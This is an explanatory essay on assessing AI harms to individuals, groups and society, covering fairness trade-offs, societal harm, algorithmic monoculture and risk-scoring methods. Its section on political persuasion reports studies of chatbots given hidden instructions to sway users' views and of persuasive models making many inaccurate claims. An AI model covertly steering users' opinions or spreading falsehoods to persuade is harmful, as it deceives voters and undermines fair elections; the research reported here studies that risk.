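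Women in the RMIT survey reported worse effects than men, including fear for their safety and damage to their mental and physical health. An assessor who counted only how many people in each group reported harm would rank men first and miss this difference in severity. Fear also affects women who have not been victims. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites a survey of 1,403 UK adults in which women were significantly more likely than men to fear becoming a target of deepfake pornography.

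### When a benefit is unequal

Groups can also differ in how much they gain from AI. HUDERIA tells assessors to record positive effects as well as negative ones, because discrimination can arise in both. According to Gao and colleagues' summary, a 2022 study by Andreas Fuster and colleagues found that machine learning can make credit predictions more accurate while widening disparities between racial groups, because the gains from better prediction are uneven.

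Whether an unequal gain harms the people who gain less depends on what the gain is used for and what they are owed. Suppose an AI tutor raises strong pupils' marks by ten points and weak pupils' marks by two. All of them would learn less without the tutor. But if marks decide who gets into a selective school, some weak pupils will lose places they would otherwise have won. A public school also has a duty to teach all its pupils, so it should find out why the tutor helps the weaker ones so little before cutting their lessons with a teacher.

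### Groups that discrimination law leaves out

Discrimination law may apply if most of the city's night-time applicants belong to the minority, because the time of application is then a proxy for ethnicity. It probably won't apply if they are shift workers of every background. Wachter argues that algorithmic groups rarely meet the usual tests for protection, because their members often share no history of oppression, no social identity and no characteristic they were born with. Ordinary discrimination is also wrong partly because the person discriminating regards others as inferior, which a computer sorting people by mouse movements does not do. The EU's Court of Justice has also long resisted adding new groups to the list of those protected.

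Wachter would extend protection anyway, because members of these groups, like members of protected ones, can lose things such as jobs, loans and education. She calls their position "artificial immutability" because people cannot change a characteristic if they don't know that it counts against them, or if the system keeps changing which characteristics it uses.

Every prediction sorts people into groups, so a law that protected all of those groups would forbid prediction altogether. Yet lenders have good reason to treat people who repay their debts differently from people who don't. Wachter's emphasis on control answers much of this objection. A borrower knows that late payments count against her and can usually try to pay on time, but a claimant cannot avoid a penalty for pausing at the wrong question. Control is not a complete test, though. Poverty is very hard to escape even though it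 is easy to understand, and a rule that openly penalised poor people would still be unfair to many of them. Wachter also goes too far in saying that AI makes good decision criteria "effectively impossible" in practice, since a city can choose a simple model and publish the factors it uses.

### Fairness measures that conflict

Even for protected groups, officials have to decide what should be equal. They may want innocent people in both groups to face the same risk of suspension. They may also want suspensions to be equally likely to be correct in each group. A city generally cannot achieve both if the groups commit fraud at different rates and it catches the same share of fraudsters in each.

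Let *p* be the share of a group that commits fraud, *t* the share of those fraudsters whom the city catches, and *v* the share of suspensions that are correct. For each member of the group, the city makes *pt* correct suspensions and *pt*(1 − *v*)/*v* wrongful ones. Dividing the wrongful ones by the innocent share of the group, 1 − *p*, gives the risk to an innocent member:

*f* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*

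The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relationship in 2017. If two groups have the same *v* and *t* but different *p*, then *f* must differ between them as long as the city makes any mistakes.

Suppose 4% of the minority and 1% of everyone else commit fraud. A new score flags half of the fraudsters in each group, and half the people it flags in each group are innocent. In the minority, the city catches 200 of 400 fraudsters and wrongly suspends 200 of 9,600 innocent people, or 2.1%. Among everyone else, it catches 450 of 900 fraudsters and wrongly suspends 450 of 89,100 innocent people, or 0.5%. Innocent members of the minority are about four times as likely to lose their payments, although the score is equally reliable for both groups. To lower their risk to 0.5% without making suspensions less reliable, the city could catch only about 12% of the minority's fraudsters, compared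 with half of everyone else's.

The city has better options than picking a fairness measure at random, even though some people conclude that fairness is a matter of taste. It can reduce its mistakes, since the conflict shrinks as *v* approaches 100%. Having a caseworker properly check each file before a payment stops would help. The city can also consider who is harmed by each kind of error. A wrongful suspension harms an innocent claimant, while missed fraud harms the city, which can better afford the loss, so the risk to innocent people should come first.

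The formula does not justify the city's original score either. If the score were equally reliable for both groups and caught the same share of fraud in each, a ninefold gap would require the odds of fraud to be roughly nine times as high in the minority. To test that, the city would need to check a random sample of claimants, because its existing records depend on whom it chose to investigate.

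## Harm to societal structures

Societal harm is harm to an interest that society as a whole shares, such as fair elections or the rule of law. In the city, it affects even residents who have never claimed a benefit.

In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021) argues that such harm is separate from anything the direct victims suffer. She distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm. She defines collective harm as the sum of the harms to a group's members, which leaves out cases like that of the Havasupai, where the tribe had a complaint of its own. Societal harm is harm to an interest that everyone shares, including people the system does not directly affect.

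Smuha's example for equality is a facial recognition system that discriminates against people of colour. Those it scans suffer individual harm, and together they suffer collective harm. Everyone else also has an interest in living in a society that treats its members as equals. For democracy, she cites the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consultancy used Facebook data to profile voters and target them with political messages. If such messages change the result of an election, the outcome also affects people who never saw them.

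Her example for the rule of law resembles the city's case. Officials increasingly rely on software to allocate benefits, detect tax fraud or predict reoffending. Someone has to turn legal rules into code and training data, usually out of public view, and the official who signs the decision may be unable to tell whether it is lawful. When there is a backlog, a thorough check looks like just a delay. The city's caseworkers, who have ninety seconds per file, remain formally accountable for every suspension, although none of them has really applied the law to the claimant's situation.

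### Why individual complaints miss it

The law mostly waits for people to complain about their own losses. Smuha gives three reasons why this leaves societal harm untouched.

People often don't know that an AI system has harmed them, and can't prove it if they suspect it, which she calls the knowledge gap problem. The threshold problem is that a loss may be too small to justify the cost of a complaint. A claimant whose payment arrives a week late might pay €20 in overdraft fees, and a lawyer would charge far more. The egocentrism problem arises when people accept a practice because they gain from it. Someone who shares her data in return for a free app also helps the company draw conclusions about people like her who haven't agreed to this. In the city, the mother might take her €4,000 and drop her appeal, and then no court would examine the score.

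All three problems also leave individual harms without a remedy, so they don't prove that societal harm is a separate kind of harm, but they do show why the number of complaints is a poor measure of it. Individual rights also protect more people than the argument suggests. In the SyRI case, which Smuha cites, a Dutch court ruled in 2020 that the legislation behind a government system for detecting welfare fraud breached the right to privacy, and the ruling protected people who had never gone to court.

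Smuha adds that societal harm tends to appear late and to have many causes. Several companies may supply parts of a system, several departments may run it, and dozens of organisations may use it. Each can truthfully say that its contribution was small. She compares this with pollution and borrows her remedies from environmental law, which lets people challenge some decisions without showing that they were personally harmed.

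### Can anything but a person be harmed?

Some philosophers would reject harm to societal structures as a category because they think only individuals have lives that can go better or worse. On this view, "harm to democracy" can only be shorthand for harm to citizens, and an assessor who lists both counts the same loss twice. Another worry is that a government could invoke harm to society to silence critics or override somebody's rights.

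One reply is that some goods, unlike income, are shared by nature. No payment to individual voters, for example, would replace a fair election. The sceptic can accept this and still insist that elections matter only because they matter to people. Even then, an assessor cannot find the whole harm by adding up what happened to the people an AI system dealt with directly. Voters whom a hidden campaign has persuaded may be content with their choice. The people who lose are those whose candidate would otherwise have won, and they may never have used the system.

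Assessors still risk counting the same harm twice. In the city, the 4,000 lost incomes belong under harm to people, and an assessor should not enter them again under harm to society. The harm to society is that all residents lose an administration that follows the law.

In a 2023 post on a London School of Economics blog, Jun-E Tan criticises Smuha for not clearly distinguishing collective from societal harm, and uses relational theory to separate them. Tan pictures society as a network in which dots are people and lines are the relationships between them. Individual harm damages one dot, collective harm damages many, and societal harm damages the lines, including those between people whom no AI system has harmed directly. She draws on the legal theorist Jennifer Nedelsky, who argues that people become autonomous through good relationships with family, teachers and the state, rather than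 through independence from them.

A broken friendship may harm only the two friends, as a sceptic could argue, but an assessor who looks at each friend separately could easily overlook the harm. Relational theory is more convincing as advice on where to look for harm than as proof that society can suffer. Tan's own example shows how hard such harm is to establish. Researchers found that political adverts on climate issues in Europe reached far fewer older people than younger ones. Tan infers that seeing such different material makes groups more hostile to one another, but the researchers did not measure how people felt about each other.

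### Small effects that add up

Suppose that 5 million voters use the same chatbot, and it persuades one in 500 of them to vote for the candidate its owner prefers. If that candidate would otherwise have lost by 8,000 votes, these 10,000 votes change the result, even if they all come from people who would have stayed at home. If they come from people who would have voted for the other candidate, 4,001 are enough, because each switch narrows the gap by two votes. The chatbot can therefore change the result even though each user has only a 0.2% chance of being persuaded.

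The example depends on all the shifts going the same way in the same contest. A chatbot that moved 5,000 people in each direction would not change the result. Persuasion is also not wrong in itself. A candidate who wins 10,000 votes with good arguments harms nobody, but a company that secretly instructs its chatbot to favour one side deprives voters of a fair contest.

There is now strong evidence that chatbots can persuade people who discuss politics with them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and then rated it again. On average, the conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated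 that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. In the experiment with a follow-up, roughly two fifths of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. This counts against one popular fear about Cambridge Analytica, that psychological profiles give a campaign special power over voters. Making many factual claims worked best. In the most persuasive set-ups, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and nearly 30% were inaccurate, compared with 16% across all conditions. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the falsehoods were probably a by-product of producing so many claims. They could damage public debate even if nobody changed their vote.

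In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and as briefly as a human, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to a charity. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on political behaviour in experiments that included signing real petitions.

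*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) includes an experiment with 5,267 people in which a chatbot was no more persuasive than a 30- to 60-second campaign video. A campaign that replaced its videos with chatbots might therefore persuade no more people.

In all these experiments, the researchers arranged the persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested something closer to the secretly biased chatbot in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They built a chatbot platform and gave 3,160 registered US voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Others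 used an ordinary version, and some of these had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion by a chatbot moved opinion on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. One openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. The hidden version had few chances to work because it raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, 40% of participants never encountered the subject. The brief mentions were also weak, as people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard more of its arguments but changed their opinions no further. Participants with the biased version were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it, which would lose a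 real company customers.

Velez and colleagues also treated one survey question as a hypothetical vote and estimated that hidden persuasion shifted the result by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). That interval includes zero, the 0.2-point shift (one voter in 500) in the invented election, and much larger shifts. An experiment of this kind would need nearly half a million participants to distinguish 0.2 points from zero, so a chatbot could swing a close election through an effect too small for any ordinary study to detect.

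These experiments measured opinions, petitions and donations, but not votes in an election. To estimate the effect on an election, a forecaster has to guess how many people discuss politics with chatbots, how long the effects last and whether rival campaigns cancel them out. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, of US conversations in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and only 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote. That makes large effects unlikely for now. But a determined company could do more than the experimenters did, for example by training a model to persuade instead of only giving it instructions, and people may start asking chatbots about politics more often.

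### The same mistake everywhere

AI can also harm society by making the same mistakes in many places. Suppose ten employers each use a program that wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants. If the programs make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is 0.2^10, or about one in 10 million. If all ten use one program that always gives the same answer, the chance is 20%.

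The number of mistakes is the same whether the employers use independent programs or share one. If 1,000 good applicants apply to all ten employers, they receive about 2,000 wrongful rejections in total. With independent programs, the average applicant gets two and almost nobody gets ten. With a shared program, 200 applicants get ten each and the other 800 get none. An auditor who checked only one employer would find a 20% error rate either way and could not tell whether the program was shared.

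Buying language models from different vendors gives less protection against shared errors than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one set of questions, pairs drawn from 71 models did so 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. On another set, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with an expected 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

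Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with real résumés. Twenty employers each chose a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had picked people by independent lotteries, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. With the language models, the figure was around 20%. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, in which case consistently rejecting them was correct.

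Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, made some progress in separating good judgement from shared bias. They asked ten models to choose between pairs of invented candidates and counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine models usually preferred the rival. Ten independent coin tosses would exclude about 1% of candidates. The models excluded 5.6% before further training to follow instructions and give useful answers, and 17.3% after it. Most of the increase came from the models agreeing more about non-demographic traits, probably skills and qualifications, which is what an employer would want.

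The finished models excluded 20.1% of candidates aged 45 to 58 and 14.5% of those aged 22 to 35, although the researchers had given both age groups the same profiles. An older applicant whom one model marks down for her age is therefore less likely to find another that won't. The ten models were fairly small and anyone can download them, so the figures may not hold for the strongest commercial systems.

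The best evidence from real applicants involves an older technology. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained data on 3.4 million people who applied for jobs at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that had applicants play online games and compared their play with that of existing staff. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% received a recommendation to reject for all ten. If the decisions were independent, at the average rejection rate of 42%, this would happen to only about one applicant in 6,000. This comparison is rough because people who apply for ten jobs may choose unusually selective ones, but Bommasani and colleagues also found more repeated rejection than chance would produce.

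Part of the explanation may be that pymetrics stored each applicant's results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days, so one bad session could hurt a person's applications to several employers. The data don't show which of the rejected people would have done the job well, so they can't establish whether the shared rejections were errors. The researchers calculated that every applicant would have received at least one recommendation if they had applied for all 1,746 positions, though no real applicant could do that.

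Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object that shared hiring software may change who is left without a job but does not increase the number of people who are. Ten employers with one vacancy each will hire ten people whatever program they use. If the first employer takes the top candidate, the second takes the next on the list. When Kim and colleagues simulated a market of this kind, applicants who got jobs ended up with employers they liked better if all the employers used one model, because the favoured candidates could choose between several offers.

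This objection is a good answer to the claim that shared screening causes unemployment, and none of the studies measured an effect on unemployment or pay. It is less reassuring for the people ranked lowest, because ten people who are each out of work for a month are usually better off than one person who is out of work for ten. The objection also assumes that the number of places is fixed. If ten cities bought the same fraud score, an innocent claimant who moved from one to another could lose her payments again, and no other claimant would gain from it.

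Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the information that employers lose by sharing a single program. Several different programs can identify talents that one would miss. A single program could combine the results of many, but they doubt that this is practical. They add that sharing may make discrimination easier to find, because investigators have only one program to examine.

### Harm from lawful products

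*Collective Societal Risks* (2026), by the Swedish National Board of Trade, a government agency, analyses effects that build up when millions of people use lawful AI products every day. Secretly biased chatbots and discriminatory hiring software, by contrast, may well break the law. The analysis sorts the effects of lawful products by whether they affect the information people receive, the way they interpret it or what they do.

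One of its examples is a teenager who pauses on a weight-loss video. The recommender system, the software that chooses what to show next, treats the pause as interest and offers more extreme videos about dieting, while showing medical advice less often. The videos may all be legal. Chatbots, by contrast, give broadly similar answers to everyone who asks, and the Board is concerned that they present disputed questions as settled to a very large audience.

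EU law deals better with illegal content, defective products and identifiable victims than with harm to societal structures. The Board acknowledges that existing laws cover parts of the problem and proposes no new legislation. It wants regulators to recognise such harm as a category of risk and to use the powers they already have.

Even if a harm has to be wrongful, a series of lawful steps can cause one, because an act can be lawful and still wrong. Factories that each stay within their permits can poison a river together, and a factory owner who knows this and could cheaply prevent it but does not has wronged the people downstream. The same reasoning applies to a company whose own data show that its recommender system is making teenagers ill, but much less to a company that could not have known or whose contribution made no difference.

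The Board describes the evidence as stronger than people often acknowledge, but much of it is indirect. One of its main sources is a Facebook experiment with 61 million users, published in 2012, which tested messages encouraging people to vote. It is good evidence that a small nudge can affect many people, but it did not test a system that learns what to show each user. The Board concedes in its footnotes that researchers still disagree about the importance of filter bubbles, where people mainly see views they already hold. It also concedes that there is little evidence of effects on trade, and its account of investors turning away from Europe because algorithms favour gloomy stories is hypothetical.

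Claims about trust are weaker still. Velez and colleagues asked about trust only in the chatbot itself, and found no clear difference between people who used the biased version and people who used the ordinary one. To learn whether AI makes citizens trust courts, elections or one another less, researchers would have to follow people for years and find a comparison group whose news, search results and public services did not already depend on the same systems.

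## How severity and likelihood are scored

An organisation can rarely deal with all the harms its AI system could do to people, groups and society at once. Most frameworks therefore rank the harms by rating each one for severity and likelihood and combining the two ratings. Every way of combining them, however technical it looks, involves a judgement about how much worse one harm is than another.

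### Why severity comes before likelihood

Scale, scope and reversibility, the three parts of severity, come from the non-binding UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The UN's guide to the principles, *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), defines scale as how grave an impact is and scope as how many people it affects now or will affect later. Reversibility, which the guide calls "irremediable character", covers any limit on restoring people to a position at least equivalent to the one they were in before the impact. Money counts as a remedy only as far as it restores them to that position, and back payment, for example, does not undo an eviction.

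An impact can be severe on one of these grounds alone, so an eviction is severe even if it affects only one family. The commentary to the principles, which the non-profit Shift reproduces in its *Pillar 2*, notes that small firms can also have severe impacts and must then take measures that match the severity.

Under Principle 24, a company that cannot address everything at once should start with the impacts that are most severe or that delay would make irreversible. The guide gives the example of unfairly dismissed workers, who may have to move away to find other work if the company takes too long to reinstate them. In the city, a claimant whose rent is due on Friday should come before one with savings. The ranking only sets the order of work, and the company must still address the remaining impacts in order of severity, because international law does not rank human rights against one another.

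Under the United Nations guide, severity "must be the dominant factor" when human rights are at risk, and a low probability alone cannot justify giving a severe impact lower priority. In ordinary risk management, by contrast, a company may accept the risk of a terrible event if it is improbable enough. One good reason for the guide's rule is that a company taking many small risks can offset its losses with gains elsewhere, but a claimant who loses her home cannot. Likelihood is also easier to misjudge than severity, because a new system has no record from which to estimate it, whereas any housing adviser can describe what an eviction does to a family.

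Taken literally, though, the rule would require the city to work on a one-in-ten-million chance of a death before it dealt with thousands of near-certain wrongful suspensions. The guide is not quite consistent about this, since it calls probability "a primary factor, alongside its severity" for harms that have not yet happened, but its checklist includes whether severe impacts get priority "regardless of its probability". On the most workable reading, the city may postpone work on an unlikely harm only if it could fully undo that harm, because the guide treats reversibility as a key factor in deciding whether a company may delay. Somebody still has to decide when a possibility is too remote to plan for.

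### HUDERIA's risk analysis

HUDERIA applies the same three parts of severity, along with probability, to AI and extends them to democracy and the rule of law. A committee that worked from 2019 to 2021 asked the Alan Turing Institute for a first proposal, and a successor committee adopted the methodology in November 2024. The Council of Europe's 2026 edition adds checklists for the first stage, a four-step context-based risk analysis.

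The first is scoping, in which a team with both technical and non-technical members describes what the system is for, what data it uses, how far people intervene in its decisions, who it could affect and who is responsible for what. In the city, the team would write down that the score can stop a person's income, that some claimants have no savings, and that caseworkers sign decisions based on a model they did not build.

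The team then looks for risk factors, which are conditions that make harm more likely without necessarily causing it. Some exist in the area where the city uses the system, such as a history of investigating one minority more than others. Others come from design, such as training the model on records of those investigations, or from deployment, such as giving caseworkers ninety seconds per file.

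In the third step, mapping, the team lists the rights and public interests at stake and describes each possible impact on each affected group. It estimates scale, scope, reversibility and probability for every entry. "Wrongful suspension" would appear several times on the city's list because its consequences differ between claimants with and without savings.

The last step is triage. If the impacts are insignificant or unlikely, the team can stop there, so harmless systems don't go through a long procedure. If a system is incompatible with human rights, the organisation should not build or use it. For serious impacts that fall short of this, the team may consult affected people and carry out a fuller assessment. During triage, the team also compares the system's benefits with its risks.

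The fuller assessment revisits the same four variables after the team has worked out how each harm could come about. At this stage, the Council of Europe asks teams to look beyond the single system. For example, if the housing office's software uses the benefits office's fraud flags, a flag might also lower a claimant's place on the housing list. Each office would find a modest effect in its own assessment and miss that the same people were losing both their income and their chance of a home.

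Teams may combine the variables however they like, but the Council of Europe suggests that any method take into account both grave effects on a few people's human rights and slight effects on many people's, since an average can hide either. Thirty evictions affect only 0.03% of the city's 100,000 claimants, and a small loss of privacy looks trivial in any one file, even if the city imposes it on every claimant. For democracy and the rule of law, the Council suggests that teams look for wide and lasting effects. In the city, these would include caseworkers gradually losing the habit of applying the law themselves, and residents no longer being able to find out why an office decided as it did.

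The legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, objected to including democracy in the Turing Institute's proposal because it is hard to define a benchmark for the level of democracy and to quantify an AI system's effect on it. This is a strong objection to putting a number on democracy, but a weaker one to describing the effect in words, which HUDERIA also allows.

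HUDERIA lets a team use a formula, a table, a set of rules or plain description, so two teams could both follow it faithfully and rank the same harms in opposite orders. Under HUDERIA, teams that have to set priorities should consider the relative probability and severity of impacts, but the framework does not repeat the UN guide's rule that severity dominates.

### Why arithmetic on ranks misleads

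The most familiar method is to number the levels and multiply them. Suppose the city rates severity and likelihood from 1 to 4. Eviction after a wrongful suspension is rated 4 for severity and 2 for likelihood. The city also pools claimants' tax, housing and health records to feed the model, and the resulting loss of privacy is rated 3 for both. The table compares the two harms under four methods, all of which keep the levels in the same order.

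| Method | Eviction | Loss of privacy | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the levels | 4 × 2 = 8 | 3 × 3 = 9 | Privacy |
| Relabel severity 1, 2, 4, 8 and multiply | 8 × 2 = 16 | 4 × 3 = 12 | Eviction |
| Relabel both scales 1, 2, 4, 8 and multiply | 8 × 2 = 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 | Tie |
| Add the original levels | 4 + 2 = 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 | Tie |

The evictions and the pooled records are the same in each row. The levels are ordinal, meaning that they give an order but no distances, like finishing places in a race. A runner who comes second may be a tenth of a second or ten minutes behind the winner. Multiplying levels therefore gives a score that depends as much on the numbers used to label them as on the risks themselves.

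Multiplying likelihood by severity makes sense when both are real quantities. If a claimant has a 4% chance of wrongly losing €4,000, her expected loss is €160, whatever labels the form uses. With ranks, the calculation hides a judgement the city has to make about how much worse one harm is than another. If eviction has a likelihood score of 2 and loss of privacy has a 3, eviction comes first only if it is more than one and a half times as bad. Severity labels of 4 and 3 imply that eviction is a third worse, which puts privacy first, while labels of 8 and 4 imply that it is twice as bad, which puts eviction first. Most people would want to discuss openly how much worse eviction is, instead of leaving that to whoever numbered the form.

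Ranking harms by severity and likelihood can settle some comparisons. If one harm is more severe than another and at least as likely, it comes first whatever numbers are given to the ranks, as long as the numbers keep the same order. Ranks alone don't settle the comparison when one harm is more severe and the other is more likely, which is when officials most want a formula.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) criticises failure mode and effects analysis, a method engineers have long used to find out how a product could fail. The method rates annoyances, failures of minor and major functions, and dangers to safety on a single severity scale from 1 to 10. The analyst then multiplies severity by other ratings, including one for how easily the fault can be detected. A fault that is easy to detect can therefore get a much lower priority, even though the hazard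 is no smaller.

Severity levels can be very far apart. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) defines six levels, which start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths. The second level starts at 20 times as many deaths as the first, and the sixth at more than 140 times as many as the fifth. An assessor who multiplied likelihood by the level number would treat 500 million deaths as only six times as bad as one death.

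Someone must also decide which harms share a level before any scores are calculated. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study involving 272 experts from around the world, uses a five-level scale with examples for each type of harm. Level 2, called "minor", covers non-fatal injuries, including severe ones, and financial losses from $10,000 to $1 million. It also covers election interference, "clear to systemic discrimination", and significant to severe restrictions on the rights of thousands of people. The city's treatment of its minority would probably count as minor on this scale. Experts may have good reasons to keep the upper levels for deaths and disasters, but a reader who sees only "minor" in a summary will not know that it includes election interference.

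### The Turing Institute's additive index

The Turing Institute's proposal for the Council of Europe adds ranks instead of multiplying them. The Institute was aware of the criticism of risk matrices and justified adding on the grounds that the levels are roughly logarithmic. On a logarithmic scale, such as the Richter scale for earthquakes, each step stands for a multiple of the step below, so adding steps corresponds to multiplying the quantities behind them. Addition therefore still relies on an assumption about distance, namely that every step on a scale is the same multiple, which is why the last two rows of the table agree.

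The index has three parts. Gravity runs from 1 for minor or moderate harm to 4 for catastrophic harm, such as loss of life. The number of people affected adds 0.5 for up to 10,000 people, 1 for up to 100,000, 1.5 for up to a million and 2 for more. Likelihood runs from 1 for "unlikely" to 4 for "very likely". The total ranges from 2.5 to 10, and the proposal sorts it into four levels:

| Total | Risk level |
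|---|---|
| 5 or less | Low |
| 5.5 to 6 | Moderate |
| 6.5 to 7.5 | High |
| 8 or more | Very high |

Suppose the city rates eviction as a critical harm (3) in a system that affects 100,000 people (1), and its likelihood as possible (2). The total is 6, a moderate risk. If the loss of privacy is a serious harm (2) in the same system (1) and is likely (3), the total is also 6, so the city cannot use the index to choose between them.

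In the proposal, one step up in gravity counts as much as two steps up in the number of people affected, which is roughly a hundredfold increase. This protects small groups from being outweighed by large ones, but the proposal doesn't explain why the figure should be a hundred rather than ten or a thousand. The bands are also very wide, so a system that affects one person gets the same points for scope as one that affects 10,000. If the city cut its wrongful suspensions from 4,000 to 40, its scope score would still be based on 100,000 claimants, and only the likelihood rating could reflect the improvement.

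Severity can contribute up to 6 points and likelihood up to 4, which the proposal justifies by the priority that the UN gives to severity. A likely minor harm can still outscore an unlikely deadly one. An unlikely harm that kills thousands of people scores 5.5 (4 + 0.5 + 1), while a very likely minor harm to more than a million people scores 7 (1 + 2 + 4). The index was intended only as a first estimate of how much scrutiny and consultation a system needs, but these scores matter if they determine how closely the system is examined afterwards. The full assessment that was to follow put severity first and likelihood second at most.

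Mantelero also criticises the proposal for giving no reason for the exact ratio of 6 to 4, and for tying each level of gravity to a duration. Critical harm is treated as enduring and serious harm as temporary, although a serious harm can be irreversible. Another objection is that the proposal counts people in absolute numbers, which is a poor measure when an AI system affects almost all of a small community. The index is also easy to misapply. One of the proposal's own examples, a likely and serious harm from a system affecting up to 10,000 people, is rated high risk there, but the formula gives 5.5, which is moderate.

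The methodology that the Council of Europe later adopted kept the variables without prescribing this formula.

### Ranking harms from incident records

Another way to score severity is to learn from harms that have already happened. In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) used 816 annotations of incidents in a database run by AIAAIC, the group behind the harm taxonomy that Pownall defends. Experts had recorded the kind of harm in each incident and which of nine groups, such as users, workers and vulnerable people, suffered it. Vei and colleagues argue that annotators may agree that bodily harm is worse than financial loss without agreeing how much worse, so a measure should use only the order in which they rank harms.

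Their measure, AIH, gives each category of harm a score between 0 and 1. The researchers put the affected groups in order of severity, from lowest to highest, and calculate what share of a category's incidents falls on each group. They then plot a curve with the running total of these shares on the horizontal axis and the group's rank, divided by the number of groups, on the vertical axis. The score is the area under the curve. If straight lines join the points, the area comes to

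AIH = (*r* − ½) / *M*

where *r* is the average rank of the affected groups and *M* is the number of groups. On this measure, political and physical harms scored highest, although harms to human rights and civil liberties had the highest counts, with 40 annotations for vulnerable groups and 39 for users. This makes sense for setting priorities, since the most frequently reported harm need not be the worst.

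The measure depends on distances after all, because its formula averages ranks and so treats every step between neighbouring ranks as equal. Suppose one kind of harm always falls on the fifth of nine groups, while another falls half the time on the first and half the time on the ninth. Both have an average rank of 5 and a score of 0.5. Whether they are equally bad depends on how far the ninth group's harm exceeds the fifth's, which the ranks don't measure. Vei and colleagues report that their results stayed stable when they changed the order of the groups or added errors to the annotations. That is reassuring about this set of incidents, but the measure still assumes equal steps.

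A more serious problem is that Vei and colleagues base severity on which group is harmed, not on what happens to it, so a brief annoyance to someone in a highly ranked group counts for more than the death of someone in a lower-ranked group. The approach does draw attention to vulnerable people, which company checklists often fail to do. But the annotators were invited experts, so the scores reflect what experts noticed about those people, not how they would describe their own losses.

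*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) applies the same measure to MIT data in which each incident already has severity ratings for different types of harm. This is an improvement because a death and an annoyance no longer get the same rating when they happen to the same group. Among direct harms, malicious content had the highest concentration of severe ratings.

Incident records are a poor source for likelihood. They include harms that somebody noticed and reported, but not the number of times people used similar systems without harm. The city's secret profile of a claimant would not appear in them. The records can show an assessor which harms have happened elsewhere and how bad they were, but the assessor still has to estimate how often those harms would happen in the city.

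### A separate rating for each right

Another problem with giving a whole system a single score is that good marks in one area can make up for bad marks in another. In the Canadian government's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, as Mantelero described it in 2024, officials answer a questionnaire that gives up to 126 points for impact. Fundamental rights account for at most 20 of these, or 16%, while data management accounts for 44. Officials also earn separate points for consultation and safeguards. If they earn at least 80% of the points available for these, the tool takes 15% off the impact score; otherwise it takes off nothing. Mantelero found no evidence for either the 80% threshold or the 15% deduction. The deduction applies to the whole score, so better data security could offset some of the points added for discrimination.

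*Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* (Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues, 2025) presents FRIAct, a method that gives each right in the EU Charter a separate numerical score. A questionnaire about the system's purpose, technology and affected people produces a general risk indicator. A table then combines severity and probability into a score for each right, and the method merges that score with the general indicator to produce a final score for the right. Cosentini and colleagues try the method on LoanLens, a credit-scoring system that combines conventional machine learning with generative AI.

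Numerical scores make it easy to compare a system before and after a change, and FRIAct has one version for use before deployment and another for monitoring afterwards. But the scores are still based on judgements. One question is whether a generative component that uses personal data could produce unexpected or undesired content. The only options are "yes", which counts as risk level 10, and "no", which counts as 1. An honest deployer of a language model would have to answer yes, whether the model rarely makes a harmless mistake or regularly makes up debts that people don't owe. Because the questionnaire describes the system as a whole, that one answer can affect the scores for several rights.

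Mantelero's method for EU-funded researchers rates each right on four levels, expressed in words, and never averages the ratings. The method builds on his 2024 article, in which likelihood combines the probability of a bad outcome with exposure, the extent to which the people at risk could be affected. Severity combines the gravity of the harm with the effort needed to overcome and reverse it. Rijo reports that the May 2026 note keeps these four elements.

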